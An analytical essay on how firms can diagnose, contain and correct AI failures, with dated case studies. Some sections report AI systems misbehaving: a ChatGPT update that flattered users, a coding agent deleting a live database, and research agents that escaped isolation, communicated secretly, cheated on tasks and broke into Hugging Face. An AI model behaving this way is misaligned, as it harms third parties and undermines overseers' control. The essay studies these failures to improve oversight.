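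A proof may not carry over to a retrained model either. When Somani retrained the 8,000-weight model with the same design, his method could no longer prove, for half the inputs, that small disturbances would leave the model's choices unchanged. He found no wrong choices, and removing one type of component solved the problem. But a vendor that updates its model every few months would have to expect this kind of difficulty with each update.

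Somani acknowledges that for the small model, which had 128 possible inputs per task, trying them all would also show whether the circuit agreed with the reference program. The solver is worth using for questions that have no finite list of cases, such as whether any disturbance below a certain size could change the answer.

Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical for larger sets of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, and a customer's complaint is usually longer than that. Proof becomes practical only if the inputs follow a pattern that a solver can handle without listing them all. "Every refund request more than 30 days after delivery" is easy to define by date, but it is hard to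 describe all the ways that customers might word such a request.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call neural-network verification an open problem despite years of effort in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical question in the competition is whether a small change to one image could alter a classifier's answer. Even for such narrow questions, the proofs often assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so the result for a borderline case can differ on an actual machine.

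*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds that researchers have turned to other kinds of guarantee for large language models. These cover a filter placed around the model, average behaviour over a range of prompts, or the actions a system takes while running, but none covers the worst that the model itself could compute.

Certification in Somani's sense therefore exists for small networks and narrow properties, but nobody appears to have achieved it for a large deployed model. Somani does not aim to prove that a whole model is safe. He compares the task to securing a web browser, where engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely but not that the browser will never crash. This is a reasonable research goal, but The Signal's fraud example is impractical as advice to a bank in 2026, because the bank cannot buy what the example describes.

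### What an audit can establish

A firm that falls well short of Somani's standard may still want to know why its system failed. How much an auditor can help depends on their access to the system, which Casper and colleagues divide into four main kinds.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and the resulting outputs | Failures that a query happens to trigger |
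| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Clues about which inputs to try next |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Causes inside the model, and abilities that normal use does not show |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, details of use and the firm's own test results | Causes in the data or in design decisions |

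An auditor who can only send queries sees the combined effect of the model, its filters and the rest of the system. In the refund case, such an auditor could show that the agent grants late refunds but could not tell whether the model or the document store was the cause. An auditor with outside-the-box access would find the Christmas policy without examining the model's weights. This may well be the most valuable kind of access for a deployer, and the firm already has most of what it requires.

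Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show what white-box access adds. If an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, queries can only produce examples in which it seems to treat them alike. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence of equal treatment. Finding a trace would be less helpful. To reply politely, a refund agent has to register that a customer is ill, so a trace of the illness in its activations would not show that illness affects its refund decisions.

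Auditors need to query a system even when they have other kinds of access to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who studied the vendor's weights but never queried the retailer's agent would know nothing about the Christmas policy.

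People given better access may still be unable to use it. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) distinguish complying with a technical requirement from having the capacity to govern. Their example is Basel II, an earlier version of the international bank capital rules, under which banks disclosed their internal risk models as required, but regulators lacked the technical skill to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed. The consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis.

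Engin and colleagues write about states, but the same thing can happen inside a firm. A risk committee can receive a complete file on the refund agent and approve it without having anyone who could check any of its claims. We need the evidence on review to judge how often audits miss causes in practice.

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, also thinks that compliance can create a false sense of control, but proposes a different solution. McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, compares what an AI system can do with what its governance covers. McCann calls rules about things the system cannot do "theater" and says incidents happen through abilities that no rule covers. In one hypothetical example, a firm checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data. The agent instead puts the data into a web address and opens it with its browsing tool, which nobody is checking, so an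 audit of the email filter would find nothing wrong.

McCann proposes letting the agent request actions but never perform them. A separate component checks every request against fixed rules and carries it out or refuses. This generalizes the fixed check on the payment tool and requires no understanding of the model. It therefore counts against Somani's view that control depends on being able to debug the model, at least for actions a rule can describe. McCann concedes that a system built this way will carry out even a bad policy. The system also cannot check whether a customer who asks for a refund on day 20 is telling the truth about a broken kettle.

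Documents and committees do not supply the ability to diagnose failures, but governance also includes decisions about money and contracts. Management can hire engineers, require them to keep traces, and refuse to buy from vendors that will not give notice of updates. Engin and colleagues think institutions often lose control at the point of purchase, when they cannot specify what they need or test a supplier's claims. Space Coast Daily itself calls the shortage of diagnostic ability "fundamentally a governance problem, not a technology problem", and Somani advises the people who set budgets to start building that ability now.

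### Readable systems and accountable firms

Some critics of explainability argue that people may be unable to control even a fully readable system, because seeing how a decision came about does not give anyone the power to change it. Engin and colleagues write that an institution can fail to exercise meaningful oversight even of a fully interpretable system. In their view, accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility for a decision and that others can sanction, remove or overrule.

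A lender might use a credit model so simple that every applicant can see how many points each debt took off their score. If the lender has no appeals process, an applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's debt will understand why they were refused but still won't get the loan.

The objection correctly shows that diagnosis is not sufficient, but Somani's argument requires only that it be necessary. Whether it is necessary depends on what the firm has to correct. When the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer on day 20, a manager can compare the delivery date with the policy and pay the refund without knowing why the agent refused. If the customer never complains, the manager will not know there is a mistake to correct. Finding the other customers who received the same wrong answer requires checking every refusal by hand or working out what the failures have in common.

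## Whether to wait for better tools or build diagnostic capacity now

Finding out what a batch of wrong refusals have in common takes records, software and staff time, and a firm has to decide when to start paying for them. Space Coast Daily presents this as a choice between waiting for the methods behind debuggability to mature and building the firm's own capacity now, and it favours building. But most parts of diagnostic capacity don't depend on unfinished research.

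### The case for waiting

Firms mostly wait by default, and hardly anyone seems to defend waiting as a policy. Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, describes this habit in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026). He says that when a model gives a confident wrong answer that nobody can explain, most teams log it, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on, because the model works "98% of the time" and they are under pressure to deliver the next feature. A proper investigation can take a long time, and many organisations don't budget for one. Debes is speaking from experience and cites no survey, so the 98% is illustrative.

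There are still decent arguments for waiting, and one is that an immature tool can make a firm more confident than it should be. Imagine a scanner for the insides of models that catches 60% of serious faults and never raises a false alarm. If one model in five has such a fault, the probability that a model has a fault despite passing the scan is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

A clean scan roughly halves the risk, from 20% to 9%. That is useful, but a manager who reads "passed" as "safe" and removes the reviewers may end up with bigger losses than before. The 60% detection rate would also be hard to establish, since nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model to check the scanner against.

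In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes requiring companies to scan their models yet, because the practice is so undeveloped that it isn't clear what a law should require. He adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that overly prescriptive rules could impose tests that waste time without improving safety, which he calls "safety theater". He supports waiting only on mandates, and wants companies to spend much more on interpretability research.

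Methods also go out of date. By Amodei's account, Anthropic began studying language models in 2021 by looking at single neurons, and found that most of them responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called features, that correspond to clearer concepts. By 2025 they had moved on to circuits, which are groups of features that work together. A firm that trained its staff in each method would have retrained them twice in about four years. Models change too, and Somani's trouble with his retrained 8,000-weight model suggests that a method can stop working even when the model's design stays the same.

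Goodfire guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, and a retailer is unlikely to outbid an AI developer for one of them. A firm that waits may eventually be able to buy diagnostic tools it could not build itself. Goodfire hopes to offer tools that trace a bad output to particular parts of a model and its training data, much as a debugger does for ordinary software. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions.

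These are good reasons for a retailer not to hire an interpretability team, but they are barely relevant to whether it should keep a copy of last month's prompt.

### Waiting to deploy

A firm can also wait by keeping the system out of use until it has a way to understand the failures. It then gives up the system's benefits in the meantime, instead of carrying the risk of using it.

Amodei reports that the second kind of waiting is already common. Many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications don't use generative AI because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Sometimes the law rules it out, as in his example of mortgage assessment, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

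Amodei (2026) has since made a similar argument for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes that developers slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used the time well. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he asked "what would you do with the extra time?" He saw little sense in a pause then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

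The question also applies to a single firm. If a retailer delays its refund agent for a year without studying anything in the meantime, it may have better tools made by others at launch, but it will know no more than it does today. A limited trial with complete records would teach it more.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that firms need opaque models for most high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* recommends inherently interpretable models, which a person can follow directly. Examples are a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds and subtracts points.

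Her argument starts from the weakness of explanations added to a black box afterwards. Such an explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because it would then be an equivalent model and the firm wouldn't need the black box. If the explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

Rudin then challenges the belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts about each case, she finds that the difference is often small or absent. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She and her colleagues produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups:

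- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

The three-rule model predicts no arrest for everyone else, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin thinks such models are common. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that at least one is simple enough to read. Finding it can take more computation and expertise than training a black box, and a company can't charge much for three short rules. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

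For operational risk, the main attraction of such models is that people can repair them. If a lender's scorecard starts turning away good borrowers after a data feed changes format, an analyst can see which line is giving the wrong points. (Caruana and colleagues chose a readable pneumonia model for much the same reason.)

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data, and a list of three rules can't discuss a broken kettle with a customer. But the retailer could have a language model read the customer's message and draft the reply, while an ordinary program compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit and decides on the refund. Unlike a check on the payment tool alone, the program would prevent both refunds after the limit and wrong refusals based on the date. The model could still misunderstand what the customer says is wrong with the kettle, so the retailer would need another way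 to diagnose that part of the system.

### When the tools might be ready

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He called this an "MRI for AI". He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

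Detecting most problems would still fall short of diagnosing them. The problems on Amodei's list, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, also differ considerably from those of a refund agent. And researchers still had much to find in 2025. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The known share would then be about 3% or less.

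There is more evidence of progress since then than of success. In January 2026 Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun using interpretability to audit new models before releasing them. Anthropic (2026) then set a broader goal, with a target date of 1 October 2026, that included using interpretability findings in assessments of each model's behaviour. On 19 October, in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that interpretability evidence appears in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In the same update, it retired the broader goal while it considers which goals would do most to make its models behave as intended.

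The roadmap neither repeats nor withdraws the 2027 target, and none of the remaining goals concerns interpretability. Using a method in every assessment is progress, but it doesn't show that the method catches most problems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still lists how well developers can look inside a model as one factor in whether people lose control of it.

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever fully understand a large network. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked what finished interpretability would look like and found no clear answer. It might be a list of every feature, a readable program that does what the network does, or an explanation in plain language, though it is unclear whether that would explain each word, sentence or paragraph. Segerie also observed that researchers mostly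 discovered a behaviour by ordinary testing and used interpretability to explain it afterwards. The essay predates Anthropic's pre-release audits, so its complaint about a lack of practical use is now less convincing than its question about the end point.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that researchers should aim to understand AI systems fully, but concedes that this "might not even be possible". Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can devise, so the field measures progress with weaker ones. Gao thinks researchers could reach the milestone of an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. One commenter on the essay called the larger goal unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. Another, who supports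 the work, suggested calling a research direction promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

A firm doesn't need full understanding because it only has to find the cause of one failure at a time, so partial tools may become useful long before researchers settle this dispute. But no firm can sensibly plan around a date. If a firm waits for mature tools and Amodei's bet proves right, it will be waiting until some time in the 2030s.

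### The case for building now

Somani argues that waiting is risky because firms are deploying AI faster than they are learning to control it. Space Coast Daily therefore advises firms to hire teams that understand both AI and formal methods, set internal standards for when a system must be debuggable, and favour vendors whose systems they can verify. Since nobody appears to have certified a large deployed model in Somani's sense, a retailer that hired a formal-methods team would have little for it to do. A more practical suggestion is to ask of every purchase whether the firm can fix it if it breaks, along with the usual questions about accuracy, speed and cost.

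Debes's case depends less on future methods. He thinks a confident wrong answer often teaches a team more about its model than a thousand correct ones, because it shows where the model's limits are. A team that logs the failure and moves on doesn't learn from it. Debes also expects explainability to fall further behind as models become more complex if firms carry on as they are, in which case waiting won't close the gap.

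OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users gives this view some support. Goodfire points out that expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt "off", and concludes that better interpretability tools might have let the company trace that impression to a specific change. A cheaper remedy might also have worked, such as tests for flattery and a rule that no release goes ahead until somebody has investigated the testers' complaint.

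Delay also costs money. With its cap and reviewers in place, the retailer's refund agent loses $8,000 a month, and a repair would cut this to $1,600. If an engineer could find the fault from records, each month without those records costs $6,400, or about $77,000 a year. That would cover perhaps half the cost of employing an experienced American software engineer. The retailer can justify a full-time investigator only if that person also looks after other systems, or if failures like the bad update, which cost $68,000 in three days, are likely enough to matter.

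### The parts of a working capacity

The retailer could start with a system inventory, which lists everything that affects the agent's answers and names a person responsible for each item. The list would include the model and its version, the prompt, the document store, the search settings and the payment tool. Making the list might be enough to reveal that nobody is responsible for removing old policies from the document store. It would also show whether another system, such as one that drafts emails to customers, reads the same documents. If so, that system may also be offering 90-day refunds.

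Next, the retailer would ask the vendor for a specific dated version of the model, where the vendor offers one, and save a numbered copy of the prompt, documents and settings at every change. When the wrong refunds come to light, an engineer can compare the dates of the changes with the date of the first wrong refund. If that refund went out on 3 March and the colleague edited the prompt on 10 March, the edit didn't cause it. A change on 2 March is a plausible cause, though many other things may have happened that day.

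Full traces have to include the text that the agent's search returned. Without it, an outdated policy can look the same as a learned tendency to give way to sick customers. Traces also need the results of tool calls, because the order system might have given the agent the wrong delivery date.

Storing all this is cheap. If each trace takes up 100 kilobytes, 100,000 cases a month come to 10 gigabytes. Thirteen months of traces, enough to compare one Christmas with the next, would fill 130 gigabytes. Standard cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, or about $2.60 a month for all of them. If the traces helped an engineer repair the agent one week sooner, they would save nearly $1,500, enough to pay for more than 40 years of storage. The engineer's time setting up the recording and the work of protecting the data will cost far more than the storage.

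Replay needs its own software. A replayed conversation must not send a customer real money, so the engineer has to replace the payment tool with a dummy that records what the agent tried to do. The other tools have to return what they returned in the original conversation, because the order may have changed since. The engineer can then start swapping parts, though it may take 59 runs per swap to rule out luck. At an invented but plausible five cents per run, that is about $3 per swap for one conversation.

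Once the retailer has diagnosed a failure, it can turn the case into a test. As Debes's description of ordinary practice shows, adding only the failed conversation to a test set will catch little beyond an exact repeat. The retailer should add variations, such as requests on days 29, 30 and 31, each with and without a mention of illness. It also needs cases in which the agent should pay, because otherwise an agent that refuses everybody would pass. Running 200 such conversations ten times each before accepting a vendor's update would cost about $100 at the same price. The tests would catch a return of the tendency to give way to sick customers, but might well miss a new fault.

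A triage procedure sets out what staff should do first and when they should stop. Debes would have a team first ask whether the problem arose in training or while the model was running. The team would then look at similar inputs to see whether the failure is isolated or systematic, and check whether the model's confidence reliably indicates how often it is right, before trying methods for explaining the output. A retailer using a vendor's model can't examine how the model was trained, so it would do better to save the traces, look for similar cases, check recent changes and then swap parts. For the refund agent, the search for similar cases might show that nearly all the wrong refunds involve customers who mention illness. The procedure should also specify when staff escalate the problem to the vendor.

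This work takes more than software skills. An engineer who has never worked in customer service may not realise that the shop began selling mobility aids in the month the trouble started, which someone from the refunds team might mention in the first five minutes. For most of the faults considered here, the retailer needs an engineer and someone from the refunds team for a few days, not one of Goodfire's 150 researchers.

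The retailer's contract should require the vendor to give notice before the model changes, keep the old version available for some months afterwards, and help with serious failures, because the retailer can't do these things for itself. The vendor could tell the retailer whether other customers had reported the same behaviour after the update, and only the vendor could train the tendency out of its own model. Debes treats a vendor that can't explain its system in plain language as a warning sign, and he doubts that "I trusted the vendor" will be much of a defence when something goes wrong. A small customer may not be able to get these terms from a large AI company, but it can find out before signing which ones the vendor refuses.

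### What a firm loses through delay

The parts differ in how much a firm loses by postponing them.

| Part | What happens if the retailer starts a year late |
|---|---|
| System inventory | Staff can list today's components, but may not remember when earlier ones changed |
| Fixed versions | Unsaved prompts and documents are lost, and the vendor may have withdrawn the old model |
| Full traces | Nobody can recreate the missing year |
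| Replay software | An engineer can write it then, and it will work on any complete traces the retailer has kept |
| Tests from past failures | Staff can build them from saved traces, but without traces they must wait for new failures |
| Triage procedure | A manager can write one in a few days, though staff will have mishandled some failures by then |
| Investigators | The retailer can hire them, but they will need time to learn how its refunds work |
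| Vendor contract | The retailer must wait for renewal or bargain after a failure, when it needs the vendor most |
| Tools for reading internals | The retailer can adopt one when it appears, and it will probably be better than today's |

The best arguments for waiting apply to the last row. Someone who buys an interpretability tool in 2030 instead of 2026 loses little except the explanations the earlier tool would have provided for failures in between. The worst losses come from not saving traces and versions, which are among the cheapest things to keep.

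A firm waiting for better tools has a further reason to keep traces now. If a tool arrives in 2030 that can show why a model gives in to customers who mention illness, an investigator who wants to apply it to a failure from 2026 would need the exact text the model received and the weights of the version in use. With both, the investigator could run the model again and largely reconstruct its internal activity, even if nobody recorded it at the time. A deployer that hosts open weights can keep both, but one that uses a vendor's interface can keep only the text and must rely on the vendor to have kept the weights.

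Vendors may not have the missing traces either. Anthropic develops tools to monitor how its models behave in live use, but Amodei notes that it does so only when customers allow it. A retailer that has opted out for good privacy reasons can't expect the vendor to produce its conversations a year later.

Anthropic has made interpretability central to its work, but it is also putting effort into ordinary records. Its roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities, which it will use AI to analyse. In May 2026 it also reported a major project to improve how it retains data for certain future models, for safety. These records are meant mainly for catching theft, sabotage and dangerous behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about everyday failures. But they suggest that a company with unusually good access to its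 models' internals doesn't expect that access to replace a record of what happened.

### Objections to building

Storing full traces creates a privacy problem because the refund agent's conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes descriptions of illnesses. European data-protection law bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but some firms also have a legal duty to keep logs. Removing sensitive details before storage can destroy the evidence needed to diagnose a failure. If a filter deletes every mention of illness, nobody will discover that those mentions trigger the wrong refunds.

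The retailer could keep complete traces for, say, 90 days, and after that only those of known failures plus a random 1% of the rest for comparison. It could delete names and card numbers at the start, since they are unlikely to affect a refund. But a fault that affects one case in 1,000 and goes unnoticed for 90 days would leave about one example a month in the sample, which is too few to show a pattern quickly.

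Traces are also a target for theft, because they combine information the retailer previously kept in several places. Encryption and strict access limits reduce this risk but don't remove it. For some firms, such as a clinic whose AI system takes notes on patients, the risk may justify keeping traces for a much shorter time. The clinic should then accept that it won't be able to diagnose some failures.

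Small firms can fairly object to the cost of building diagnostic capacity. At the same error rate, an agent handling 500 refund requests a month would make two or three mistakes, costing the shop about $200 in total. An employee could check every case, and investigating the mistakes would cost more than it saved. The shop should save its prompts and documents, keep traces for a short time, and skip the rest of the list. If something serious happens, it can hire an outside investigator, who will have at least some records to examine.

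Firms may also buy monitoring software that nobody uses. The teams Debes describes already log their failures but lack time to investigate them, so they would ignore another dashboard too. A manager has to provide that time by budgeting hours for it and deciding which features can wait.

A drill would show whether the money has improved the retailer's ability to diagnose failures. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately put a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded. The retailer can do a simpler version in an afternoon. Someone puts the old Christmas policy into a copy of the refund system, runs a few hundred conversations, and gives the traces to whoever would be on duty. If that person can't find the cause because the traces leave out the retrieved documents, the retailer can start recording them the next day.

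## Whether failures can be contained and corrected before their cause is known

In a real failure, unlike a drill, nobody knows the cause in advance, and people may be harmed while engineers look for it. AI companies have published dated accounts of several failures, so we can check how much anyone knew about the cause when the harm stopped.

In the table, "corrected" means the organisation removed the cause and did not just limit the harm. "Explained" means it published an account of the cause, though its engineers may have known the cause earlier. A dash marks a date that the cited accounts do not give.

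| Failure | Began | Noticed | Contained | Explained | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update that flattered users (OpenAI) | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27–29 April | 2 May, provisionally | – |
| Coding agent that deleted a live database (SaaStr, using Replit) | Mid-July 2025 | Mid-July | Mid-July | – | Replit began changes about 20 July |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | User reports in early August, investigation in late August | From 4 September | 17 September | 4–18 September |
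| Stray characters in Claude's answers (Anthropic) | 25 August 2025 | – | 2 September | 17 September | 2 September |
| Claude dropping the likeliest next word (Anthropic) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | – | From 4 September | 17 September | By 17 September, by replacing the faulty step |
| Agents' intrusion into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | First signs in spring 2026, intrusion 11–13 July | Late May, 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | 5–6 July, but it failed; then 19–29 July | 26 August | – |
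| Agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 2026 | August 2026 | – | – | – |
| Research model reaching the internet during training (OpenAI) | 20 September 2026 | 20 September, by OpenAI's count | – | By 23 October | By 1 October |

### Putting the old version back

OpenAI could not yet say what had gone wrong when it withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025 and watched the reaction over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model's behavior, which included feeding users' doubts and anger as well as flattering them. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which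 took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

On 2 May, OpenAI gave what it called an "early assessment" of the cause. The update had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Training had begun to reward the kinds of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

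Finding out which of three changes was responsible, alone or in combination, could have meant training and testing eight versions of the model. OpenAI's rollback removed all three at once, along with any good they did. It required a manager willing to withdraw the update and engineers who had kept the old model ready to run. OpenAI also had to know that the update had caused the problem. This shallow diagnosis was easy because the problem began just after a release that reached everybody.

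Governance worked less well before the release. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, as the retailer might try a new version of its refund agent on 5% of cases. But those users liked the update, so the results counted in favour of launching it. A staged release limits harm only if the firm measures the right thing, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

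Restoring the old model also did not change the training methods that had produced the new one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to training and further guardrails among the next steps. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. Unlike the rollback, these measures could stop a later update from going wrong in the same way.

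### Three bugs at once

A rollback takes longer when nobody knows which change to reverse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. All three were in the systems that run the model, not in its weights.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long texts. On 25 August, a faulty configuration began putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into some code. At about the same time, a change to how Claude selects each word exposed a bug that sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration.

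Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and a fault of that size is hard to see in an average. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers judged 5% of normal answers and 25% of misrouted ones to be bad. The misrouting would then raise the share of bad answers from 5% to 5.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, Anthropic would have to grade about 300,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from after it began.

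On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. With the same invented figures, the share of bad answers would be 8.2%, and about 950 answers from each period would be enough to detect the rise. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with such a seemingly ordinary change.

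The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause. Some users had consistently bad service while others noticed nothing, because the system tended to send a misrouted user back to the same wrong server. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported, so the engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

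Once the engineers had located a fault, they could usually act on it. They reversed the faulty configuration on 2 September and began deploying a fix for the misrouting on 4 September. By then the misrouting had lasted 30 days, compared with about four days for ChatGPT's flattery. Anthropic could have stopped the misrouting just as quickly if it had known where to look. Because the delay was in locating the fault, a rule requiring a rollback within an hour of finding the faulty change would have made little difference.

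Anthropic did once act without confirming a bug. It had rolled back the word-selection change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and it rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 too as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there after extensive investigation. This was sensible because the old code was available and restoring it had little downside.

Incomplete knowledge also made it hard to tell when the incident was over. On 9 September, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded that Anthropic had declared two bugs resolved, one affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic rolled back the word-selection change for another model, Claude Opus 3, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same bug.

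The history of that bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that, under one setting, Claude occasionally dropped the most probable next word. They added a workaround. By August 2025 they believed they had found the root cause, which was that different parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and so could rank different words first. The engineers fixed this and removed the workaround.

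The precision problem was real, but the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on unrelated operations or on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

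For about eight months, a workaround had held back a fault that nobody fully understood. The fault came back when engineers acted on a correct but incomplete explanation. A firm in this position should keep its workaround for a while after the repair and then remove it separately, so that if new trouble appears, the likely cause is clear. More workarounds wouldn't have resolved the fault, though. Only further diagnosis revealed the approximate method, which Anthropic replaced with an exact but slightly less efficient one. It could do this without waiting for the makers of the underlying software to repair their bug.

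### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI contained a failure and restarted its system, but the failure returned within about a day. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities, using AI agents that were meant to work separately and without internet access. But many of them exchanged messages and reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody had told them to, so this was an operational failure rather than deliberate misuse.

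METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report show that people at the company saw parts of the problem well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to the technical report, responders traced the activity to the hacking test and the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and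 other signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service they shared. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and built a new copy. This also wiped the message board as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

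OpenAI had responded as if the problem were a break-in to one service. But the research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access existed, and the repair did not address what the model had learned. This is good evidence for Somani's claim that a firm cannot reliably repair a failure without knowing what caused it.

Finding the missing knowledge did not require looking inside the model, though, because an internal team had already seen that agents were communicating. The leaders responsible for the July response did not grasp how much this mattered. Better reporting between teams, which is a matter of governance, would have helped. A strict stop rule might also have prevented the attack if it had ended the tests on 27 June and kept them off until someone had reviewed everything known about the agents' behaviour.

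It is unclear what ended the attack. METR found that activity fell after many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion, replaced at least some of the stolen credentials and made the incident public on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, the day after an alert about activity on its own systems.

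The second containment was much broader than the first. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests, removed the accounts that agents had created and cut off the research environment's outgoing network access. By 23 July it had shut down the work using that family of research models, although it found and closed another version on 29 July. A system inventory should reveal leftover versions like this one. The company did all this weeks before it published an explanation. The shutdown required less knowledge than the 5 July repair because OpenAI didn't have to guess which part of the system was at fault.

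### From an explanation to a correction

OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August, naming four patterns of behaviour: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up nearly 50 times as often as the others.

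The investigators also reviewed training records. They found that some forms of cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without those rewards and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

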